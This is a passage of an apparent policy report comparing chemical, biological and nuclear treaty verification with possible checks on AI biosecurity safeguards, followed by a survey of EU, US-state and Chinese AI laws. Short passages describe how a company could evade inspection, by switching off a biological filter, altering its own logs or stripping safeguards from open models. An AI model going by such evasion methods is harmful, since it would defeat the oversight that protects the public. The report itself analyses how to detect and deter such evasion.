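The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 parties, according to the Russian news agency TASS. It also defines banned weapons by their purpose, but its drafters added lists of chemicals for inspectors to work from. Members declare their weapons and the factories that make or use listed chemicals above set amounts, along with many other large chemical plants. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then choose sites to visit and compare the declarations with what they find. They supervised the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes, which members completed in 2023.

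Chemical weapons are easier to check for than biological weapons in one important respect. A military stockpile of nerve gas takes tonnes of particular ingredients, and inspectors can compare how much of them a factory bought, used and sold. The Chemical Weapons Convention also benefited from the support of large chemical companies, which helped design the inspections and backed the treaty partly because it restricted trade with countries that stayed outside. The drug and biotechnology companies that opposed routine visits under the BWC protocol faced no comparable loss of trade if their countries stayed out.

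In the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, delivered to the OPCW in November 2026, Britain welcomed a return to 241 industry inspections in the 2027 budget. These inspections provide reassurance about declared industry but do much less to find what a government has left out of its declaration.

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows any member to request a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member's territory, and the OPCW's executive council can block it only by a three-quarters vote. The host gets as little as 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive in the country, but it can take up to 108 hours after that to let them into the site, and it can cover sensitive equipment unrelated to the treaty. No member has ever requested a challenge inspection. If a government accused a rival and inspectors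 found nothing, the accuser would look foolish and strengthen the rival's position, and it might face a demand for an inspection in return. Each year without a request has probably made a first request look more aggressive.

Members have still broken the ban. Syria joined in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but OPCW investigators later found that its forces had kept using sarin and chlorine. The British government says Russian operatives used a Novichok nerve agent in Britain in 2018, and it also accuses Russian forces of using riot control agents as weapons in Ukraine. Russia denies the accusations. Members added Novichok agents to the treaty's lists only in 2019. The treaty's ban by purpose already covered them, but inspectors had no declared amounts to check.

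The inspections have been useful despite the violations. OPCW laboratories and investigators gave governments evidence about Syria that did not depend on any one country's intelligence service. When the Assad government fell, inspectors had years of records to guide the search for what it had hidden. Britain reported that inspectors verified the destruction of 42 more chemical munitions in August 2026, nearly 13 years after Syria had promised to declare everything.

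### Where the BWC talks stand in late 2026

In 2022 the BWC's members put verification back on their agenda. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over that year's review conference, called the preceding impasse a "21-year-old deadlock", according to a United Nations transcript. They gave the new Working Group seven subjects, including compliance and verification, and asked it to consider "possible legally-binding measures". They hoped it would finish before the end of 2025.

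The December 2025 session closed without a final report, as CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) records, and members scheduled three more one-week sessions for 2026. Russia also blocked the agenda of that month's annual meeting of members, so the meeting lasted only a day.

CBW Events reports that by the end of the August 2026 session, delegates had agreed formally or informally on 93.5% of the words in the draft text. The remaining text included some of the hardest parts to agree on. The United States raised questions about the phrase "legally-binding" in the section on verification. Importing countries still wanted to be able to challenge refusals to sell them biological equipment, while exporters wanted to keep the final decision. Most delegations supported the general direction of the draft, but Russia and Iran had raised objections in recent sessions, and one country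 can block a consensus.

Progress on verification was real but very small. Delegates expect to recommend another body, an open-ended working group whose task would be to develop measures to detect and deter violations. On 21 August, more than 30 years after VEREX, they settled most of what the group may discuss. A Dutch facilitator resolved the disagreement by following the structure of the BWC's Article I, with one paragraph on prohibited activities, one on agents and their quantities, and one on equipment and means of delivery, according to a United Nations transcript.

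The Working Group has five days of negotiation left, in December 2026. If it adopts a report, the review conference in 2027 can decide what to do with it, and the chairman wants some measures ready to start then rather than wait for the next conference in 2032. Without a report, Bencini warned, the process "risks imploding". Richard Guthrie of CBW Events doubts that many members would pay for another four years of talks. Some delegates have already raised the possibility of moving the work to another treaty, such as the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) adds that any new bodies will need money and staff to achieve anything.

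### President Trump's proposal for AI-based verification

Although the United States had stopped the protocol, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025 that it would lead an effort to enforce the BWC "by pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, urged members to spend less time on the proposal's details and to use the political opening.

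The United States gave few details of the proposal. In October it described the idea more loosely to a UN committee, as a "suite of trustworthy 21st century tools" with AI prominent among them, and invited every country to help develop them (United States, 2025). At the BWC meetings in December, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno presented the idea at a lunchtime side event. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a sceptical account by a long-standing observer of the meetings, reports that he listed ways AI could help countries fill in their yearly returns, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and improve DNA screening. When he turned to verification at the end, he did not mention AI. The American delegation had submitted no working paper on the proposal.

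In CBW Events (2025), Guthrie read the event more generously, taking the presence of such a senior official as a sign of political attention. But when the August 2026 session opened, the only working paper before the delegates was from Iran, on a different subject. The American president had promised to enforce the treaty, but his diplomats were now questioning whether new checks should be binding.

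AI could still help by comparing a country's returns with its scientific publications, patents and equipment purchases, and finding discrepancies that a small team of analysts would miss. But false positives would be a problem. Suppose the world had 10,000 relevant laboratories, 10 of them working on weapons, and a system flagged 90% of those 10 and 5% of the rest. It would flag 9 weapons laboratories and about 500 others, so fewer than 2 in every 100 flags would be correct. Someone would have to visit the flagged sites to tell them apart, and the BWC gives nobody that right. Russia or China would also want to know who had trained the system and on what data.

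Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, calls proposals for an international agreement on the use of AI to make biological weapons "disconnected from reality". The record since 1972 supports him if he means an agreement that would stop a determined state. That record is weaker evidence against an agreement on companies' safeguards, which would have different requirements.

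### What carries over to AI safeguards

The most useful lesson for drafting is to require acts that an outsider can observe. A promise never to let AI help with biological weapons would have the same problem as the BWC, because inspectors would have to judge what a user or laboratory intended. A promise to test every model above a threshold, or to screen every DNA order, would be easier to check. An agreement could also follow the Chemical Weapons Convention in combining a broad ban with a narrower list for inspectors. The Novichok case suggests revising that list without waiting for an attack.

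Protecting secrets would be at least as hard as it was in 2001, given what an inspector could learn or copy. AI companies therefore have reason to do as the drug companies did and oppose inspections they did not help design. Governments would also benefit from agreeing early on which military sites are off limits, because the participants in the trilateral visits postponed that question and the visits then collapsed over it.

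A checking system also should not depend on one government accusing another. Challenge inspections have gone unused for almost three decades, while routine visits to chemical plants cause little offence because everyone gets them. Random test orders to DNA suppliers and regular tests of public chatbots would work the same way. The BWC's long dispute over countries that could not buy fermenters would probably return as well, this time over foreign scientists whom American companies bar from using their models.

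Some of the old obstacles would matter less for AI safeguards. Outsiders can already test both hosted and open models, whereas Western governments could not test what Biopreparat was doing without going inside. The standard of proof could also be lower. Mahley wanted checks that would expose a government determined to cheat, but an agreement meant to keep terrorists from misusing commercial AI would mainly need checks that companies were not being careless.

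AI is harder to inspect in other ways. Inspectors in Iraq could trace tonnes of growth medium, and the anthrax released at Sverdlovsk left victims downwind. A company that switches off a filter leaves little evidence except entries in its own logs, which it might alter. It could also switch the filter back on in seconds, so a host with 108 hours to admit inspectors could easily hide the violation before they got in. Inspectors could watch the last declared chemical shell being incinerated, but nobody can certify that the last copy of a model has been destroyed.

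Finally, a workable agreement can begin with two countries instead of 189 that must decide by consensus. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1989 to exchange data on their chemical weapons and visit each other's sites, more than three years before the Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature.

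## What nuclear arms control shows

The United States and the Soviet Union had been inspecting each other's missile bases for a year when they agreed in 1989 to visit each other's chemical weapons sites. Governments have since checked limits on nuclear weapons mainly by counting missiles and warheads, keeping accounts of uranium and plutonium, and monitoring for test explosions.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that the strongest verification system of each kind had no known major failures and had detected the few known attempts at serious violations. Weaker, earlier systems missed violations. Nobody can count violations that were never discovered, but this record is still much better than the BWC's.

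### Counting missiles and warheads

The first US–Soviet limits, agreed in 1972, relied on "national technical means", the satellites and other equipment that each country used to watch the other from outside. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites, which could photograph objects as large as missile silos. But the images couldn't show how many warheads a missile carried or what a factory was assembling.

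The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 added inspectors on the ground. It banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. *State Department on 1987 INF Missile Treaty* (2001) records that the United States destroyed 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846, all by May 1991. The two sides first declared their sites, 31 American and 133 Soviet, and then checked each other's declarations. After that, each could make up to 20 short-notice visits a year, a limit that later fell to 10. When inspections ended in May 2001, the United States had carried out 851 and the Soviet Union and its successor states 540.

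The Soviet factory at Votkinsk had assembled the SS-20 missile, which the INF Treaty banned, and still assembled the SS-25, which it allowed. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Treaty Mission*, American inspectors watched the exit and patrolled the perimeter but never entered the plant. They only had to check whether any vehicle leaving contained an SS-20, so the Soviet Union could keep the rest of its production secret. A data centre has no comparable exit to watch, because a chatbot's dangerous answers leave through the same cables as its harmless ones.

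The United States later accused Russia of developing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. The inspections had ended by then, so the United States had to rely on intelligence, much of which it kept secret for years. It withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

The New START treaty, which took effect in 2011, allowed each country 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads. ("Deployed" roughly means ready to launch.) An earlier treaty had assigned each type of missile a number of warheads, so counting launchers gave only an upper limit, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Under New START, inspectors could check the real number on a missile:

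1. Twice a year, each country declared how many warheads its deployed missiles carried, in total and at each base.
2. Between declarations, it notified the other country when missiles moved or changed status.
3. When inspectors arrived at a base, the host told them how many warheads were on each missile there.
4. The inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads. The host could put covers over them, provided that the inspectors could still see how many there were.

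Inspectors could make up to ten such counts a year. If a country had secretly added a warhead to one in ten of its missiles, a single random check would have a 10% chance of detecting this, and ten checks would have about a 65% chance. Detailed declarations also helped. Baker points out that a country that has to report the numbers at every base must tell much more specific lies, which a visit to one base can expose. An AI company that had to declare its filter exemptions would run a similar risk if it lied.

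By early 2021, the United States and Russia had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 21,727 notifications under New START, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance*. They stopped inspections in April 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. In February 2023, Russia suspended its participation, citing American support for Ukraine, and stopped sending data, and the United States then withheld its own data.

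Even without declarations or inspections, American officials were highly confident that Russia had not gone far above the New START limits in 2024, according to the U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025). But they thought Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of the year and might have exceeded it by a small number, which they could not check. They could still object that Russia had breached its duty to admit inspectors, however many warheads it had. An AI agreement with the same kind of duty would let a government object to a refused inspection without having to prove that a filter was off.

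New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to keep to the treaty's main limits for another year, without verification, but the United States did not formally respond (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). President Trump said he wanted a better treaty. In late September 2026, a Kremlin spokesman said talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

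Russia ended its part in the inspections because of the dispute over Ukraine, not because of a technical failure, and an agreement on AI safeguards could also collapse over an unrelated dispute. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* calls it implausible that American, Russian or Chinese inspectors will visit each other's territory soon. One of its authors has proposed "cooperative technical means" instead, in which countries would use national or commercial satellites to count each other's launchers and bombers. Remote tests of public chatbots and open models could serve a similar purpose for AI, but they would not reveal which customers are exempt from the safeguards.

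China has no experience of such inspections with the United States. It has never joined an agreement limiting its long-range nuclear weapons, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The End of New START*, and in February 2026 it said again that it would not join nuclear disarmament talks for now. The governments most important to an AI agreement would start with much less practice than American and Soviet officials gained over decades of learning what to expect from each other's inspectors.

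### Accounting for uranium and plutonium

The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty requires members without nuclear weapons to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they are not making any. Many of these countries have nuclear power stations and research reactors, so inspectors have to check that lawful material stays in lawful use. Biology laboratories and chatbots also have lawful uses, so checking them resembles this task more than it resembles counting missiles.

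The inspectors work much like auditors. Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 50 and ships out 45. It should then have 105 kilograms. If the inspectors measure only 104.5, the missing half-kilogram is called "material unaccounted for". Someone might have stolen it, but it might also be stuck in the pipes, or the measurements might be slightly wrong. Inspectors also put seals on containers and install cameras so they don't have to measure everything again on each visit.

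The IAEA judges how much missing material matters using a "significant quantity", roughly the amount that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for uranium enriched to 20% or more, 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235. These quantities allow for losses during manufacture, so they differ from the minimum needed for a chain reaction, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*.

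The IAEA also sets time limits for detecting a theft, because detection is of little use once someone has built a bomb. Glossary text hosted by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives goals of one month for material such as separated plutonium, three months for plutonium still in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. The limits can be longer in a country where the IAEA has concluded that everything has been declared. A rule on AI has no equivalent of the 8-kilogram threshold. Negotiators could set the threshold at a doubling of novices' success rates, but they could not use physics to check whether that number was right.

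Nuclear safeguards rely on physical measurements, and even these have a margin of error. A large reprocessing plant might handle 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year. If the measurements were uncertain by 1%, the error would be 80 kilograms, or ten "significant quantities", each roughly enough for a bomb. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* revisits an argument by the researcher Miller that the IAEA could not meet its detection goals at large plutonium plants. Governments accepted the system anyway, and it made theft harder and riskier.

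A much bigger gap appeared in Iraq. The IAEA had regularly inspected the nuclear sites Iraq declared, but Iraq was also running a secret weapons programme. Inspectors the Security Council sent after the 1991 Gulf War found the programme, which the routine visits had missed. The IAEA later acknowledged that its checks had worked well on declared material but that it was poorly equipped to find undeclared work.

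In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which countries can choose to adopt. Those that do must report more of their nuclear activities, and inspectors can visit more places at short notice and wipe surfaces for traces of uranium or plutonium. By March 2023, additional protocols were in force in 141 countries and with Euratom, the European nuclear organisation. Inspectors also look for contradictions between records. Baker describes how Syria bought large amounts of barite, a mineral that can block radiation, and told the IAEA it was for hospital treatment rooms. The shipping documents listed its use as filtering acid. Together with other evidence, this contradiction helped the IAEA conclude that Syria had very likely been building a secret reactor.

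Baker and colleagues similarly divide AI verification into confirming what companies declare and searching for anything undeclared. Iraq's example suggests that an agreement covering only declared models would reassure governments about honest companies but give them little information about a hidden service.

IAEA inspectors report to the agency's director general, who takes serious problems to the 35-member Board of Governors. The board can find a country in non-compliance by a majority vote and report it to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions. A single government can't block the finding, though it could under the BWC's consensus rule. Any of the five permanent members can still veto the Security Council's response.

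The board reported North Korea to the Security Council in 1993, but the Council imposed no sanctions until the country tested a bomb in 2006. The board reported Iran in February 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions that December. An agreement on AI safeguards could adopt majority voting even if its members did not want to involve the Security Council.

### How seismologists prepared the way for a test ban

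Nuclear explosions shake the ground, so scientists could design a way to detect them before governments agreed to a ban. Their work is the closest precedent for the recent expert texts on AI and biology, though the first attempt went badly.

In the summer of 1958, scientists from four Western and four Soviet-bloc countries met in Geneva at the Conference of Experts. They agreed that about 170 stations on land and 10 ships, with visits to the sites of suspicious events, would have a good chance of detecting explosions down to about five kilotons, a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb. But they had data from only one fully contained underground explosion. American tests that autumn produced weaker signals than the scientists had expected, which made underground explosions harder to distinguish from earthquakes. When the United States presented the new data in January 1959, Soviet officials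 suspected it was looking for a way out.

The United States and the Soviet Union then argued about how many on-site inspections to allow each year. By early 1963 the United States wanted seven and the Soviet Union would accept three. They left underground tests out of that year's treaty and banned the rest, which they could detect from a distance. Experts who set a pass mark for AI models could also face disputes over the number, since new models can change the evidence within months. If the parties agree in advance how to revise the pass mark, a revision is less likely to look like bad faith.

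The second attempt was slower and more practical. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, which included seismologists from both sides. The group designed a system for exchanging earthquake data and tested it in 1984, in 1991 and again from 1995, but it had no power to negotiate a ban. When diplomats negotiated a complete test ban in the mid-1990s, the seismologists could show them a working prototype.

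Governments had appointed the experts in both of these groups, but another project was unofficial. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to monitor each other's nuclear test sites. By July, American seismologists were operating instruments near the Soviet site in Kazakhstan, while the US government was arguing that it could not adequately verify a complete test ban. The Soviet Union had paused its tests, and when it resumed them in 1987, it made the Americans switch off the instruments during explosions.

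The scientists in the unofficial project still learned how seismic waves travelled through the local rock, and the Soviet Union showed that it would let foreigners put sensors near one of its most secret sites. In 1988 each government measured an explosion at the other's test site. That official experiment helped them agree on how to verify an older treaty limiting the size of underground tests, and the treaty took effect in 1990. The unofficial project was one of several influences, and the warmer relations under Mikhail Gorbachev probably mattered more.

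India blocked the treaty banning all nuclear tests when negotiators in Geneva tried to adopt it by consensus in 1996. Its supporters then took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by vote, a step the failed biological protocol never reached. But the test ban can take effect only after 44 named countries ratify it. Baker counted eight that had not ratified it as of early 2023, including the United States and China, and Russia withdrew its ratification that November. The treaty is still not in force, so nobody can use it to demand an on-site inspection.

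The nuclear test-ban treaty's monitoring network operates even though the treaty is not in force. Its roughly 300 stations pick up waves travelling through the ground, sea and air, as well as radioactive traces of an explosion. They detected all six of North Korea's declared tests between 2006 and 2017, including the first, which was smaller than one kiloton. China hosts some of the stations although it has not ratified the treaty. It is odd but encouraging that good monitoring exists here without legal force, since the BWC is legally binding but lacks good monitoring.

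The group that NTI and Concordia AI have set up to compare biological evaluations resembles the Group of Scientific Experts in some ways, but it has no mandate from governments and has not yet published any joint tests. It could start with trials like the seismologists'. Laboratories in China, the United States and Europe could each run the same harmless tasks on the same open-weight model, then find out why their scores differed. The trials would require no company secrets, and would show whether evaluators in different countries could reproduce each other's work before governments rely on it in a treaty.

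### Confirming a fact about a warhead without revealing its design

Under New START, inspectors counted covered objects without confirming that each one was a real warhead. This was safe because a country gained nothing by overstating its number of deployed warheads. An agreement to dismantle warheads would give a country a reason to hand over fakes and hide the real ones. Inspectors would have to check that each object was genuine, but a detailed radiation measurement could also reveal the warhead's design.

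An information barrier is a device that measures an object and shows the inspector only the result the parties agreed to reveal. A computer inside a sealed box might check whether the object contains more than a set amount of weapons-grade plutonium and turn on a green or red light. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such devices between 1996 and 2002, and Britain and Norway later built and tested one together. No arms control treaty has yet relied on them to check warheads.

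The host might worry that the box secretly stores the measurements, while the inspector might worry that the host has rigged the light. One solution is to build several identical boxes. The inspector chooses one at random to measure the warhead and another to take home and dismantle. The host keeps the one that measured the warhead.

In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to check a warhead without recording secret information about its design. Inspectors would fire neutrons through the warhead at a set of detectors, each of which the host had secretly preloaded with a count. If a genuine warhead would let 300 neutrons through to one detector and 450 to another, the host would preload the first with 700 and the second with 550. Every detector would then show 1,000, so the inspectors would learn nothing about the design. A fake that let 400 neutrons through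 to the first detector would make it show 1,100.

A dishonest host could preload the detectors to suit a fake, so the inspector also needs a warhead that both sides accept as real, such as one picked at random from a deployed missile. The host prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspector randomly chooses which set to use on the known warhead and which on the object under test. A set prepared for a fake would give the wrong result if used on the real warhead, so repeating the procedure would soon expose the cheating.

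Cryptographic checks on AI models, such as FlashProve, also prove a fact without revealing the secret behind it. A jointly examined computing cluster that released only a model's test results would be an information barrier too. But unlike a warhead, an AI model may not stay the same after the inspectors leave, because the company can change its filters within hours.

### How far the comparison goes

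DNA orders are easier to check than AI models in several respects, but neither is much like a warhead:

| | Nuclear warheads | Uranium and plutonium | AI models | DNA orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can inspectors count them? | Yes on missiles, with more difficulty in storage | Yes, within measurement error | Declared models, but not every copy | Yes, if suppliers' records are complete |
| How easily can someone make more? | Needs scarce material and specialised plants | Needs enrichment plants, or reactors and reprocessing | By copying files | Placing an order is easy, and laboratories can copy the DNA they receive |
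| What is visible from a distance? | Missiles, submarines and bombers | Large plants, though small ones can be hidden | Large data centres, but not models or filters | Suppliers' websites, but not their orders |
| Is there civilian use? | None | Power, medicine and research | Almost all use is civilian | Almost all use is civilian |
| What does inspection cost? | Small teams, but access to very sensitive military sites | Hundreds of inspectors and well over €100 million a year | Little for public tests, much more for access to staff and data centres | Little for test orders, more for audits of records |

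The biggest weakness in the nuclear analogy is that AI models can be copied. An inspector may notice if someone steals 8 kilograms of plutonium from a plant, but someone who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so nothing is missing. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nuclear inspectors take physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, while AI has no comparable way of detecting harmful outcomes before they happen. Methods for examining a model's internal workings are not yet good enough to produce evidence that all experts would accept.

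This objection is stronger against a treaty that promised to prove a model harmless than against a narrower rule about model refusals or DNA orders. Both sides can repeat the tests for such a rule, even if experts disagree about how well the results predict a real attack.

Baker replies that much of the method used to build nuclear verification carries over to AI. The strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. International inspectors began with research reactors and later covered all of a country's nuclear facilities, while the superpowers inspected medium-range missiles before they agreed to inspections of long-range ones. Each stage let officials find out whether inspectors could work without stealing secrets or disrupting the site. Baker therefore recommends starting with a limited verification system for AI that governments could quickly strengthen if they later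 found the political will.

Baker's optimism concerns models trained on thousands of specialised chips, which are physical, expensive and fairly easy to count. Baker estimates that direct inspection costs for these models would be similar to or lower than those governments already accept for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The estimate assumes further research on secure ways to check the chips, and it does not cover someone switching off a biological filter. Baker also thinks governments will accept less expense and intrusion for AI as long as they consider it a lower security priority than nuclear weapons.

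Nuclear history also suggests that waiting for a disaster is a poor plan. The Cuban Missile Crisis pushed governments towards nuclear agreements, and the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme led to stronger inspections, but both times governments could build on existing scientific work. The seismologists had 38 years between their first conference and the test-ban treaty. Developers of open-weight models may need only a few months to match a new capability, so governments can't wait for a treaty before starting the joint trials.

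## National laws and existing international duties

A government can bind the AI companies in its market without a treaty. The European Union, China and several US states have laws relevant to AI and biological weapons. Since 2004, every UN member has also had a legal duty to keep such weapons away from terrorists. If the main AI powers had matching laws and accepted each other's audits, they could achieve some of what a treaty would.

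### What the EU requires

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on the developers of those with "systemic risk", meaning models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones and could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. *Article 55* requires the developer to evaluate the model, including by attacking it, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

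A developer can meet these duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice or by showing the Commission another adequate method. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code on severe risks, lists biological attacks and accidents among four risks that signatories must always assess. Before releasing a model, a signatory takes these steps:

1. It defines measurable tiers of biological risk, based on what a model can do. At least one tier must be beyond the current model's abilities.
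2. It tests the model, trying at least as hard to bring out dangerous abilities as the likely attackers would.
3. Independent evaluators test the model too, with access to the version that has the fewest safeguards.
4. The company decides whether the risk is acceptable, allowing a margin for error. If it isn't, the company must hold back or restrict the model until it is.
5. The company reports to the AI Office, a part of the Commission, including at least five random samples of the model's work on each relevant test.

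This is close to the illustrative rule for testing AI models, except that each company sets its own pass mark. The Code also suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations, whereas SecureBio had a week to evaluate GPT-5.5.

A company can skip the outside evaluation if its new model is no riskier than one it has already assessed, or if it can't find qualified evaluators. It can also remove material from its report when national security law requires it. An American developer might therefore have to withhold classified results about biological weapons, which could be the results a European regulator most needs.

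After release, signatories must give some independent evaluators free access, and normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 working days. These rights are stronger than those SecureBio has in its current review for Anthropic.

### How the Commission can check and punish

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself if a company's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. A panel of independent scientists can prompt such an investigation by raising an alert.

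The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission request access to a model's weights, its source code and the servers that host it, up to everything the company's own employees can see. With access to the servers, evaluators might find customers who are exempt from the filters. The Commission can also order the company to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do, so they could use secret test questions without revealing them. When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI companies over at least the previous year.

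Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask a company to add safeguards, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market on initial evidence of a breach, before opening formal proceedings.

Fines under the European Commission's *Article 101* can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

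Refusing access is itself grounds for a fine. No other law on AI and biological misuse comes as close to combining a duty, verification and enforcement. But these powers were only a few months old in late 2026 and apply to companies, not foreign governments.

### Open models and biological models in EU law

Developers who release a model under an open-source licence are exempt from two of the EU AI Act's documentation duties, according to the European Commission's *Article 53*. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, so the developer of a powerful open-weight model must still test it for biological dangers.

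The Code requires a model with dangerous biological abilities to have safeguards that can withstand attempts to remove them, taking into account how the developer plans to distribute it. It doesn't ban releasing such a model openly, but RAND found it trivial to strip the safeguards from open models, so the developer would struggle to show that the release was acceptable. The Code may therefore rule out some open releases in practice.

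Under the Code, signatories no longer have to protect a model's weights from theft once they publish them. The Code also exempts any model less capable than at least one open-weight model. Releasing one strong open-weight model could therefore remove the duty to protect weaker closed models, even though theft would put more copies into circulation.

Biological models mostly fall outside the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models. Under the test in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a general-purpose model must have taken more than 10^23 operations to train and be able to generate language, images or video. Evo 2 took roughly 2 × 10^24 operations to train, but it generates DNA, so it would probably not count as general-purpose.

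INHR adapted its definition of a general-purpose model from the EU AI Act but added biological models as a separate category. A European government would therefore need another law to follow INHR's recommendations in full.

### American state laws

The United States has no comparable federal law. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), calls for one. For models above set levels of computing power and biological capability, it proposes mandatory biosecurity evaluations before release, monitoring for misuse afterwards and incident reporting. It also proposes tax credits or liability protection for companies that commission independent audits.

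In the United States, the main duties currently come from state law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies most of its duties to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Those risks include a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

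California's SB 53 does not set a biological threshold or require a state agency to test models. The state can punish a company for breaking its current promises but can't stop it from weakening them. For example, Anthropic could raise its CB-2 threshold again and still comply, as long as it published the change and its reasons within 30 days.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes duties similar to those in SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Illinois SB 315 goes further by providing for audits from 2028. An auditor could compare a company's records with its published promises, a check by outsiders that SB 53 does not require.

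### China's rules

China's binding rules deal with biological misuse only indirectly. Under measures that took effect in 2023, companies must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Officials can also demand an explanation of the training data and algorithms. Chinese regulators therefore have more power over a launch than California's do, but they use it mainly to control political and illegal content.

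Under a 2024 technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, testers draw at least 300 questions that a model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of them. With 300 questions, a model could answer 15 and still pass. The required topics centre on political content and discrimination, so passing would be little evidence that a model refuses questions about biological weapons. China's 2023 measures on generative AI also exclude services that companies don't offer to the public in mainland China, so they would not cover a developer that only published a model's weights for foreign users.

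China's AI Safety Governance Framework warns that terrorists could use AI to gain knowledge of biological weapons. The first version, from 2024, advised developers to keep sensitive data on such weapons out of training, so Chinese officials have already endorsed one of the safeguards that foreign experts recommend. However, the framework is only guidance, and it includes no test of whether developers have followed it and no penalty for ignoring it.

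### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and legally unenforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding".

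| Measure | Duty that bears on biological misuse | Who checks | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Evaluate models and reduce systemic risks | The Commission and experts it appoints | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework | State officials, mostly from company documents | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish and follow a safety framework | A new state office | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
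| China's 2023 measures | Pass a security assessment before public launch | Government regulators | Suspension of the service, and penalties under other laws |
| White House Accord | None in law | An external auditor | None |

State law could make up for some of the accord's weakness. If a company promised in its published safety framework to use an external auditor, SB 53 would require it to keep that promise, and California could sue if it didn't. But even a $1 million penalty would be only 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company subject to these duties.

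### The duty every country already has

The UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540 in 2004 in response to the risk that terrorists would obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it impose binding duties on all members. Under the resolution, governments must not help non-state actors get such weapons. They must pass and enforce "appropriate effective" laws that prohibit non-state actors from making, acquiring or using them, and from assisting anyone who tries. They must also control related materials through measures such as secure storage, border checks and export licences.

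The resolution fits AI safeguards unusually well because it concerns the terrorists and other private actors whom the experts from rival countries want to stop, and because it already binds the United States, China, Russia, India and every EU member.

However, checks on compliance are weak. Governments report to a committee of the Security Council's 15 members, which is assisted by up to nine experts. More than 180 countries have reported at least once, but some reports are old or lack detail. The experts use these reports and public sources to fill in a table of each country's laws. They can visit a country only at its invitation. The committee offers to match countries that need help with others that can provide it, but it does not rule on whether a country has complied.

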